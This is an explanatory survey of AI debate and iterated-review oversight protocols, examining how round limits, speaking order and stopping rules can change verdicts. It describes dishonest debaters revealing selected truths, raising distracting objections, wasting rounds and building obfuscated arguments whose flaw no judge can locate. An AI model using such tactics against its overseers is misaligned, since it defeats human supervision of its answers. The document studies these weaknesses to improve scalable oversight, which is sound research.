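# Round limits and control of outcomes in AI debate and iterated review

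## What is a multi-round oversight protocol, and who decides when it ends?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker, more trusted model. The problem matters because developers train language models partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that people may struggle to judge AI actions efficiently once AI systems match or exceed human abilities on a wide range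 of tasks.

Several proposals address this by having the AI systems argue, answer questions or criticise each other's work, and the supervisor uses that exchange to reach a judgement. Most of these protocols run in rounds. In one round, each participant speaks once, or a reviewer checks a piece of work and its author revises it. Somebody has to decide how many rounds there will be, and that decision can affect the result.

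### Four protocols

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, a person or model that reads the exchange and gives the verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates on little-known technical topics, including supersonic aircraft. In that debate, one debater argued that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for the aircraft, while the other argued, falsely, that the policy was only about exploratory research. Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each wrote three turns of at most 100 words, so the judge read about 600 words before choosing. The researchers kept the turns short to hold the attention of human judges.

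Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy using both humans and a model as the expert. The judge had to answer a question about a science-fiction story without having read it. The consultant, who had read the story, argued for one of two answers chosen at random, so the assigned answer was wrong half the time. The consultant could quote up to 500 characters per turn from stories that averaged about 27,700 characters. The researchers meant this as a worst case of RLHF, with one possibly dishonest expert and nobody to contradict it. Their judges were right 84% of the time after debates between humans and 74% after human consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that later experiments with human and AI judges also favoured debate when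 the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

In multi-agent debate, several models, often copies of one model, answer a question without being assigned sides, read each other's answers, revise, and finally give one joint answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, give the example of a puzzle about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. In the first round, one copy answered 225 and the other 595. In the second, the first copy corrected the number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. They did not both answer 595 until the third round. With a limit of two rounds, they would not have agreed, and some tie-breaking rule would have decided the answer.

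Researchers define "multi-agent debate" in different ways. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that some definitions require the models to agree at the end, some do not, and some put a judge in charge. Of the 151 approaches they catalogued, 52.3% left the final answer to the group and 39.1% to a judge. Here, the term covers any process in which several models exchange answers over rounds and produce one joint answer, with or without a judge.

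In a review loop, a reviewer criticises a piece of work, the author revises it, and the cycle repeats. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes one at OpenAI, where a small team built a software product of about a million lines without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, reviews its own changes, asks other agents for more reviews, responds to their comments and repeats this "until all agent reviewers are satisfied". Humans may review a change before it is added, but don't have to. Human checking capacity had become the bottleneck, and over time the team moved almost all reviewing to agents.

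### The 2018 proposal

Debate entered AI safety research in May 2018 with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), an OpenAI paper that started from the limits of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. They cannot demonstrate a simulated robot's backflip, but they can recognize a good one. For other tasks they can do neither. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gave the example of an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

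"AI Safety via Debate" proposes a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, training copies of a system against each other should favour honest play. The paper treats this as an empirical claim that could fail in any given setting.

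Irving and colleagues show why the stopping point matters with an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who has to decide after Bob's first statement may well choose Bali. After Alice's objection the same judge may choose Alaska, and after Bob's reply Bali again. Irving and colleagues therefore wanted the exchange to run until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than stop when the judge feels sure.

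Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue like this, so the team tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two players saw the whole image, and one had to defend the true digit while the other defended a false one. Each declared its digit in advance, and then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six. The judge picked whichever declared digit fitted the pixels better. The honest player won on 88.9% of images.

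The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the unaided judge had to choose among ten digits and the judge of the debate between two. But the researchers also played out all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. In a harder version, the liar declared no digit and won whenever the judge named any wrong one. The honest player still won 74.4% of the time, well above the unaided judge's accuracy.

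Rounds can be counted in more than one way. The six pixels made six turns, three for each player, and so three rounds, but Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes the same game as six rounds. A limit can also fall partway through a round. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study that uses debate to train models on feedback from an AI judge, compares exchanges of one, two and three turns. In the three-turn version, the first speaker also speaks last.

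### What the designer can set

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, gave the game a mathematical form that separates what a designer must accept from what a designer can choose. The designer cannot change the state of the world, how far each answer is from the truth, or which checks on the world are possible. The rest they call design elements:

- The question and the permitted answers. In the pixel game, the question is which digit the image shows, and the answers are the ten digits.
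- The permitted arguments, meaning both the language the debaters use and what they may say at each point. A pixel player may only reveal a non-black pixel.
- The termination condition, which says when the dialogue is complete. The pixel game ends at six pixels. (Kovařík and Carey prove that in their simplified model a limit even one round too short for the question can produce the worst possible error.)
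- The fact, if any, that the judge checks at the end. In their model the judge can verify only one.
- The rewards, which decide what the debaters are trying to achieve.

The designer also chooses the speaking order. Kovařík and Carey have debaters alternate, and in the version they analyse most closely, a random draw decides who goes first. A designer could also fix the order.

The protocol designer is whoever sets the question, the speaking order, the stopping rule and the way a verdict is reached, and may be more than one person. In a footnote, Kovařík and Carey distinguish the designer of the debate, the person who selects the question and the judge who picks the winner, but add that all three may be the same person. Whether these roles are separate affects how easily someone could steer the outcome. A designer who fixes the rules before someone else chooses the question has little idea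 which side the rules will favour. A company that writes the rules, picks the questions and supplies the judge for a test of its own model is much better placed to know.

### How an exchange can end

A stopping rule determines when an exchange ends. The simplest is a round limit, a number of rounds set in advance, like the three rounds in Carro and colleagues' debates. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines debate as an exchange in which neither side may concede, so every debate runs to the maximum number of turns.

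The judge can also decide when to end the session, as in Michael and colleagues' experiments, where the judge received a small score penalty for each extra round.

Other stopping rules depend on the content of the debate. Kovařík and Carey describe one for questions on which each argument is an independent piece of evidence and the debaters present their strongest arguments first. The strength of a debater's latest argument then limits how much that debater can still add. The debate can stop without affecting the outcome once the losing side can no longer move the judge past the midpoint between the two answers. Few real debates meet these conditions. Kovařík and Carey note that a judge has to apply vaguer stopping conditions, such as the debaters having nothing relevant left to say. Under the resignation rule in the 2018 proposal, the debaters decide when to stop.

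The last kind of rule ends the exchange when the models agree. Jiang and colleagues propose a protocol in which two models begin with different answers and at each turn either keep their own or adopt the other's. The exchange stops once the answers match, or at a maximum number of turns if they never do. The models can agree on a wrong answer, an outcome Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Motger and colleagues report that consensus procedures usually have a cap on turns to prevent endless loops. Because the cap applies only when the models still disagree, the designer's choice of maximum matters most in contested cases.

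### Outcome control

Outcome control is the designer's ability to change the verdict by changing the protocol while the question, the participants and the available evidence stay the same. The clearest sign of it is a verdict flip, a case whose verdict changes when only the round limit or the speaking order changes. A flip counts against the protocol only if both settings are defensible, meaning that a designer could justify either one without having seen the case, for example by its cost or by how much a judge can read carefully. A flip caused by cutting a debate off in the middle of its opening statement would not count.

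Flips are easy to miscount. Language models give varying answers to the same input, so a verdict may change even when the setup doesn't, and a fair test has to run each setting several times to measure how often that happens. Software can also produce false flips. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports an experiment that paired AI judges for up to three rounds of rebuttal. One small model's accuracy rose by almost 32 percentage points between its first verdict and its last. But the program had recorded any unreadable first answer as "A" and had not kept the raw responses, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the discussion. The paper presents the result as only suggestive.

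Outcome control differs from inaccuracy. A judge that gives the same wrong answer at every round limit is inaccurate, but changing the limit won't change its answer. The pixel judge had weaknesses of this kind. For example, it was particularly easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8.

Steering can also occur without changing average accuracy. Suppose a judge decides 100 two-answer cases and gets 80 right under a two-round limit and 80 right under a four-round limit. If the same 20 cases go wrong each time, the limit changes no verdicts. If a different 20 go wrong, a designer could obtain either verdict in 40 cases by picking the limit. A difference in accuracy therefore gives only the minimum number of verdicts that changed. In the version of the pixel game without declared digits, the honest player won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. The images and the judge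 were the same, so speaking order changed the verdict on at least 14 images in every 100. The same paper also compares four pixels with six, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit because the researchers trained a separate judge for each number of pixels.

If a verdict flips on a question with one correct answer, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. Many questions put to AI systems have no single correct answer, and accuracy scores can fail to detect steering on them. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that when a GPT model spoke first and a Claude model third, the GPT model steered over 70% of everyday moral dilemmas towards the verdict that the person asking was not in the wrong. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

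A designer can influence a verdict by controlling when an exchange ends. There are three ways to do this, and they differ in what the designer knows at the time. A designer who fixes the number of rounds in advance needs only a general sense of which side gains from a short or long exchange, but cannot react to the particular case. A designer who stops the exchange midway can. For example, someone who watches the holiday debate and wants Bali can end it just after Bob has spoken. A designer who repeats a review until it passes knows the earlier verdicts and need not influence any of them. If a flawed piece of work had a 20% chance of passing each review, and the reviews were independent, it would have a 67% chance of passing at least one of five.

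## Can the round limit decide which side wins?

In theory it can, even when both sides tell the truth and the judge makes no arithmetical mistakes. Kovařík and Carey showed this with a simplified game called feature debate, which they designed to study when arguing before a judge brings out the truth. Everyone in the game knows the round limit in advance, but on some questions the person who sets it can still determine which side wins.

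### How a feature debate works

The world of the game is an endless list of facts, each with a value from 0 to 1. In the simplest cases, a fact either holds (1) or fails (0). The true answer to the question depends on these facts and is also a number from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no for a yes-or-no question. Kovařík and Carey took the idea from the 2018 pixel game, where each fact was the value of a pixel.

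A debate with a limit of N rounds runs as follows:

1. Two debaters, who both know every fact, choose their answers at the same time.
2. A random draw decides who speaks first. The debaters then take turns, and each turn reveals the true value of one new fact.
3. After N turns each, the judge works out the expected answer given the 2N revealed facts. The judge starts with the right probabilities for every fact and updates them correctly.
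4. The debater whose answer lies closer to the judge's estimate wins. Each debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from the estimate minus their own.

Kovařík and Carey leave lying out of the analysis because it wouldn't help a debater. The opponent could point to the false statement, and the judge can check one fact per debate. A dishonest debater can therefore only choose which truths to reveal. The judge treats those facts as if they had been chosen at random.

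If the answer depends on at most N facts, N rounds are enough to reach the truth. Either debater can reveal all of them alone in N turns, and the opponent cannot prevent it. Both debaters know this when they choose their answers, so neither gains by choosing a false one.

The guarantee no longer holds when the answer depends on N + 1 facts. Kovařík and Carey measure error as the distance between the winning answer and the truth, which is at most 1. They prove that in this case the error can reach 1, and that for some questions it averages 1/2.

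### Questions that need more rounds

A round limit can make the wrong side win when the true side has more to prove. Take a claim that is true only if four facts all hold, each with an independent probability of 1/2. Before the debate, the judge gives the claim a probability of 1/16. Suppose all four facts do hold. The honest debater reveals one per round, while the opponent, who cannot refute them, reveals irrelevant facts. The judge's probability rises to 1/8 after one round, 1/4 after two, 1/2 after three and 1 after four.

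If one debater argues for "yes", the correct answer, and the other for "no", then "no" wins when the limit is one or two rounds. A three-round limit produces a tie, and "yes" wins with four.

With even odds on each fact, stopping one round short leaves the judge's probability for the claim at 1/2. The result is worse if the judge thinks each fact is unlikely: at a one-in-ten chance each, the judge is still at 0.1 after hearing three of the four. The error reaches its maximum of 1 when each value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the claim requires every value to be exactly 1. The judge then gives the last unseen value no chance of being exactly 1, and stays at 0 until someone reveals it.

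For other questions, any single fact can change the answer. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of the four facts hold, and each fact is equally likely to be true or false. The judge's probability for "yes" stays at 1/2 until the last fact comes out, because that fact could still change the answer. A debate that ends before then leaves the judge as uncertain as at the start.

Swings are more dangerous when the judge expects most facts to fail. Suppose each fact has a 5% chance of holding, but all four hold, so the true answer is "even". The judge starts with a 17% probability that the number of facts that hold is odd. As the four facts come out one by one, that probability goes to 86%, 10%, 95% and finally 0, so the judge confidently changes sides every time. Until one debater has enough turns to reveal all four facts alone, whoever speaks last wins. With a limit of one, two or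 three rounds, the designer can therefore choose the winner by setting the speaking order. If the judge's probabilities are right, all four facts hold in only about 1 in 160,000 cases. But Kovařík and Carey warn that such behaviour might become normal with a biased judge.

Distracting arguments also use up rounds. The dishonest debater reveals a fact that seems to rule out the true answer, and a second fact shows that the problem doesn't matter. In the 2018 holiday debate, the passport objection seemed to rule out Bali until Bob mentioned the expedited service. In the model, the judge's estimate drops to 0 when the problem appears and recovers when the honest debater reveals the fix, but this uses one of the honest debater's turns. Kovařík and Carey also construct problems that take several turns to explain away. If a claim needs four facts and the opponent can raise three objections that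 each take two turns to answer, the honest debater needs ten rounds instead of four. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol to reduce a related problem, in which a false argument is too complicated for the opponent to locate its flaw.

### Choosing the winner when every fact counts separately

In all these examples, the meaning of one fact depends on others. The round limit can still decide the winner in an easier case that Kovařík and Carey also analyse, where each fact counts for or against an answer on its own, like the pros and cons of buying a particular car.

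This case is simplest in log-odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are 0 at even odds, positive when the claim is more likely true, and negative when it is more likely false. Each independent fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For example, a fact worth 2.0 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Each debater's best strategy is to reveal their strongest facts, whoever speaks first.

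Suppose the judge starts from even odds. The "yes" side holds three facts, worth 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1. The "no" side holds three worth 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0.

| Round limit | Total for "yes" | Total for "no" | Log-odds of "yes" | Judge's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

"Yes" wins a one-round debate, and "no" wins a debate of two or three rounds. A designer who knows what evidence each side holds can therefore get either verdict by choosing the round limit, even if both sides behave well and the judge weighs every fact correctly.

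The distortion comes from the evidence each side has not yet used. After one round, the unused facts are worth 2.1 in log-odds for "no" and only 0.3 for "yes". Kovařík and Carey show that the judge's error in log-odds is the difference between these two values.

If these six facts are all the evidence, three rounds give the right answer. But a longer debate isn't always closer to the truth. If the "yes" side also has fifteen minor facts worth 0.1 each, and the "no" side has nothing more, all the evidence together gives "yes" a probability of 0.62. "Yes" wins with a limit of one round, loses with any limit from two to twelve, ties at thirteen, and wins again from fourteen onwards. Raising the limit from one round to ten would therefore turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Kovařík and Carey's early-stopping rule doesn't prevent this, because it only gives the verdict the full N rounds would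 have given.

The round limit affects the outcome much less when late arguments cannot matter much. Kovařík and Carey work out a case in which each fact on the list can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and each turn reveals one binary digit of one fact. If the answer can vary by at most L, N rounds bring the judge within L/2^⌊√N⌋ of the truth, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1, the judge is at most 1/4 off after four rounds and 1/8 off after nine. If the true value is 0.9, any limit of four rounds or more leaves the judge at 0.65 or higher, so the designer can't get a "no". This protection depends on knowing in advance how quickly the facts lose importance. Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates are like this.

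### Last-mover advantage and the order-reversal test

The debater who speaks last has an advantage because the opponent cannot reply. Suppose a debate lasts one round, and a true claim faces two possible objections, each with a good answer. If the honest debater speaks second, the opponent raises one objection, the honest debater answers it, and the claim survives. If the honest debater speaks first, they can answer only one objection in advance, and the opponent raises the other, which goes unanswered.

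In feature debate, the judge's final estimate for a given question and round limit can take two values, depending on which side speaks second. The side arguing for a higher number never gets a lower estimate by speaking second than by speaking first. Kovařík and Carey prove that every answer between those two estimates is optimal for a debater. If the two debaters choose different answers in that range, the second speaker's payoff is the distance between those answers.

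This puts a lower limit on the error. If the two estimates are 0.6 apart, debaters playing perfectly may give an answer at either end of the range, and at least one end is 0.3 or more from the truth. In the odd-or-even question with a surprised judge, the range can cover the whole scale from 0 to 1.

Kovařík and Carey derive a simple test from this, which is to run the debate in both speaking orders. If reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it also works on disputed questions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied AI judges on 15 legal cases that had divided real appeal judges. Some of the AI judges' results changed when the order of the parties and their arguments was reversed.

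Experiments find order effects in both directions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four AI models debate 145 subjective questions, with three turns each and a weaker model as judge. Each pair of models debated 290 times, so the second speaker should have won about 145 debates if order had no effect. The second speaker won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings. The result fits the theory, but the first speaker may also have been handicapped by arguing against its own view. It chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it, and often abandoned its own view as a result. The study found that models argue less persuasively against their own views, and the real judge did not have the personality described.

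In their 2026 debates on technical topics, Carro and colleagues changed only the order in which the judge read the arguments. Judges based on open-source models did much better when the correct side came first. One group, using Google's Gemma, was right 77.0% of the time before the debate. After it, the group was right 94.8% of the time when it read the correct side first and 29.3% when it read that side second. Neither debater gained an extra reply, so the order effect came from the judge's reading.

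Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found an advantage for the first speaker among people. Their 369 participants read AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. They picked the right culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Kovařík and Carey had anticipated that anchoring and framing could favour the first speaker in realistic debates. But Liu and colleagues used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story, so the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories also differed greatly in difficulty. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. Differences between the stories could account for much of the gap. (In groups of AI agents with no judge,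 *When Order Matters* (2026) also reports an advantage for speaking first.)

The order-reversal test doesn't show whether a verdict changed because one side had an unanswered last word or because of the judge's reading habits. A designer can use either effect to steer the verdict.

A debate can also pass the test and still be wrong, and passing does not rule out control through the round limit. When every fact counts separately, both speaking orders give the same estimate, so the six-fact example passes at every round limit even though the limit decides who wins. The four-fact claim also passes. With a limit of two rounds, the judge ends at 1/4 in either order, although the claim is true.

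In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) asked four small AI judges to compare 534 pairs of answers in both orders, a simpler task than judging a debate. Swapping the answers changed between 31.5% and 50.4% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The verdicts that stayed the same agreed with the reference answer only 60–69% of the time.

When every fact counts separately, Kovařík and Carey's early-stopping rule suggests another way to check whether the remaining facts could change the verdict, because none of a side's later facts can be stronger than its latest one. In the six-fact example, a judge who stops after two rounds has log-odds of −0.1 and knows that two facts remain, neither worth more than 1.1. Those facts could move the log-odds by as much as 2.2, so the verdict isn't settled. To use this check, the judge has to know how many relevant facts exist.

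### What the designer has to know

To choose the winner of a particular debate, the designer has to know roughly what evidence each side holds and be free to set the round limit for that question. In the six-fact example, the designer needs to know only that "yes" has one excellent argument and "no" has several good ones. When the debaters are AI systems, the designer can also learn which limit favours which side by running the debate privately at several limits.

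Even a single limit, announced before anyone has chosen the questions, favours some answers over others. Suppose a designer sets two rounds for all questions of the form "do all four of these facts hold?", again with even odds on each fact. If any fact fails, the "no" side reveals it and wins. If all four hold, the judge's probability of "yes" reaches only 1/4, and "no" wins again. The judge is right in 15 cases out of 16, but wrong whenever the true answer is "yes". A designer who wants "no" answers to this kind of question needs to know only that "yes" takes longer to prove, and nothing about individual cases.

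The same bias arises even when designers don't intend to influence the outcome. They may choose two rounds to save resources or because judges get tired, and claims with short arguments will still do better than equally true claims with long ones.

### Judges who notice what is missing

The feature-debate judge doesn't consider why a debater revealed one fact rather than another. In the four-fact debate, the "no" side can see every fact and wants to win, so if any of the four didn't hold, it would reveal that one in its first turn. A judge who understood this and saw the "no" side reveal something irrelevant would conclude after one round, rather than four, that all four facts hold.

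People may reason partly this way. In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better, with five equally good expert reports, one for each weekday. The opponent had cited Tuesday's report. Students could reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's, both in their favour, and 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday's was stronger. They argue that skipping Wednesday would look like an admission that its report favoured the other side. The groups were small, and the students were choosing a reply rather than judging a debate.

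Glazer and Rubinstein also worked out how much a better judging rule can reduce errors when the number of arguments is capped. In their model, five equally important points each favour one of two options, giving 32 possible combinations, and the right choice is the one that more points favour. The judge has time for only two arguments, and debaters can't lie. If one debater speaks and wins by presenting any two favourable points, the judge chooses wrongly in 10 of the 32 cases. The best rule for a single speaker accepts only certain pairs of points, which cuts the errors to 4. If both sides present one point at the same time, the best rule makes 5 errors. The best rule overall has one side speak first and the other reply, and makes 3 errors. Under that rule, whether a reply succeeds depends on which point it answers, even though all the points are equally important.

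Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, reach a similar conclusion with a larger example. A politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity, and can check only four examples from each of two biased economists. One economist has 32 supporting examples and the other has 8, but both can easily produce four, so a judge who only counts examples learns nothing. Heckett and Conitzer suggest that the politician announce an arbitrary preference in advance, such as one for countries whose names have seven letters, because the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit.

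One version of their method ranks all possible submissions at random, and the higher-ranked submission wins. If each economist may offer one example, the side with 32 examples wins 80% of the time. If each offers a set of four and the politician ranks the sets, that side wins 99.8% of the time. The limit on examples still matters, but raising it now helps the side with more evidence. However, ranking every set of four isn't practical, because the politician's 200 possible historical periods give about 65 million sets.

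These results weaken the claim that a short limit must favour the side with the shorter argument. They also point to another way the designer can influence the verdict, because the designer usually sets the judging rule as well as the round limit.

### Claims that the other side can challenge

Debaters in the feature model can only reveal single facts. They can't say "all four facts hold" and leave the opponent to find the exception. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical to the success of real debate. In their example, a judge must decide whether a picture shows a dog or a cat but can inspect only one pixel. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. Each claim commits the debater to something the opponent can use later. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one particular pixel, and the judge looks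 at it.

Glazer and Rubinstein describe a two-move debate for their five-point problem. One debater names three points that favour their side, and the other wins only by showing that one of the three favours them instead. This debate never gives a wrong answer, whereas the best debate limited to single arguments makes three mistakes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops a more general protocol in which an honest debater can efficiently point the judge to a flawed part of a false claim.

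Allowing challenges would settle the four-fact question in one round. The "yes" side claims all four facts, the "no" side has to name one that fails, and the judge checks that one. A two-round limit would no longer defeat a true claim just because it has four parts. The judge must be able to check the named fact, though, and if that takes another long argument, the number of rounds matters again.

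## How many rounds do the formal guarantees require?

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, shows how many rounds are enough in an idealised debate.

### A chain of moves and replies

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on what the two debaters could compute.

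Without a debate, the judge can answer only the questions that this procedure can answer by itself. If one debater may make a statement, the judge can also settle questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. For example, a debater can prove that a number isn't prime by naming a factor other than 1 and itself. If an opponent may then reply, the first debater needs a statement that will convince the judge whatever the reply. In the 2018 holiday example, two turns are enough to find the best destination if the judge can rank any two places, because Bob can beat any other choice by naming somewhere better. With a third turn, the first debater needs a statement that lets them answer every reply in a way that convinces the judge.

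Each turn adds a "there is" or a "for every" to this chain. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of questions, and level n contains the questions that a chain of length n can express. A limit of three rounds allows six turns, so it reaches level six. Most complexity theorists believe that each level contains questions missing from the level below, but nobody has proved it.

If the round limit is the same for every question, however long, debate stays on one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the limit can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect players can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, however long it has to run. One example is who can force a win from a given position in Go, if the game has a cap on moves. A novice can't judge a strong player's move, but can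 count the score after two strong players finish the game. If the players had to stop after ten moves, the novice would learn almost nothing.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many primes there are in a given range, which shows how many rounds a single question can take. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose Alice says 173. She also has to say how many primes lie in the lower half, from 1 to 512. Since her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob names that half, Alice splits it the same way, and they continue. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. After five rounds the disputed range still contains 32 numbers, and a judge with time to check one can't tell who is right. Doubling the range adds only one round.

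Irving and colleagues offered these results as analogies and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### How much the judge has to read

A debate can be long without giving the judge much to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's effort separately from the length of the debate. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge has to read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict. In their model, each side writes one bit (a 0 or 1) per round. The number of rounds is the same for every case, and both sides know it from the start. A protocol is valid only if the honest side can force the correct verdict whatever the opponent does.

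Cross-examination reduces how much the judge has to read. Suppose the answer depends on a computation by a circuit of 1,024 gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts the whole computation or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes 10 bits because 2^10 = 1,024, and then the gate's two inputs and Alice's output for it, which add 3 bits, for a total of 13. In general the judge needs at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits, so a circuit of about a million gates takes 23.

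This works because correct steps from the true inputs always lead to the true result. If Alice's result is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, and Bob can name it. If she has written the computation honestly, there is no wrong gate for him to name.

The same method also answers the question of whether an odd or even number of four facts are true, on which the last speaker could win every short feature debate. Alice says whether an odd number of the first two facts are true, whether an odd number of the last two are true, and what those answers together imply about all four. If her final answer is wrong, Bob names the faulty step and the judge checks it.

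If each side sends one bit per round, the debate about 1,024 gates lasts a little over 1,000 rounds. If messages could be any length, the debate would take one round, with a long message from Alice and a short one from Bob. A word limit can therefore cut a debate short, just as a round limit can.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a debate never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds if the judge reads at most ℓ bits. The judge chooses where to look next after seeing each bit, so there is one place the judge could look first, up to two places second, up to four third, and so on, for a total of fewer than 2^ℓ. A round in which the judge would never look at either side's bit can't affect the verdict, so the debaters can skip it, and the honest side imagines the opponent's reply and continues. For a judge who reads 13 bits, the limit is 8,192 rounds, and the circuit debate uses about an eighth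 of that.

Their main theorem is that, for every question a debate of polynomial length can settle, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. To prove it, they apply cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out, step by step, how the judge would work through the whole transcript, and Bob names a faulty step. In this theory, a judge who tires easily is no reason to set a low round limit, because the judge needs to read only a small part of a long debate.

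### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All of this assumes that Bob can find the faulty step. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. In each round, both debaters stated a few claims and objected to each other's. The next round dealt with one disputed objection. A depth limit capped the number of rounds, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

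They also used an earlier form of cross-examination, in which a debater could question past copies of the opponent. A copy didn't know what had happened later in the debate, so an opponent that changed the meaning of a claim risked being contradicted by its own past copy. The questioning took place outside the main debate and used none of the judge's time.

Dishonest debaters could also waste rounds by returning to the same question whenever a random draw let them choose the next topic, so the debate might never reach a claim the judge could settle. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by making debaters give up part of their score to choose the topic.

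Barnes and Christiano found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the step that makes it wrong. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can quickly prove that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors.

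If Bob can't tell which half of an argument contains the error, he can only guess. In a ten-round debate that halves the argument each round, he would find a single hidden flaw by guessing about once in 1,024 debates. With unlimited computing power, he would find it every time. The judge can't reject all long arguments in which nobody has found a flaw, because honest arguments can look the same.

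Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, a debater repeatedly adds a supporting claim that would be true about half the time if the answer were wrong. After ten such claims, a debater defending a wrong answer has almost certainly made a false one but doesn't know which.

One analysis concludes that if the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which have a written argument that the judge could check quickly with a small chance of error. MA lies no higher than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so extra rounds no longer let debate reach higher levels.

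### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to make Alice write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol with one round for each step of the argument, so the round limit must be at least the number of steps. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step, Alice says there is a 3/4 chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, the debate stops and human raters look at the study. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw. If Bob never objects, Alice's answer stands.

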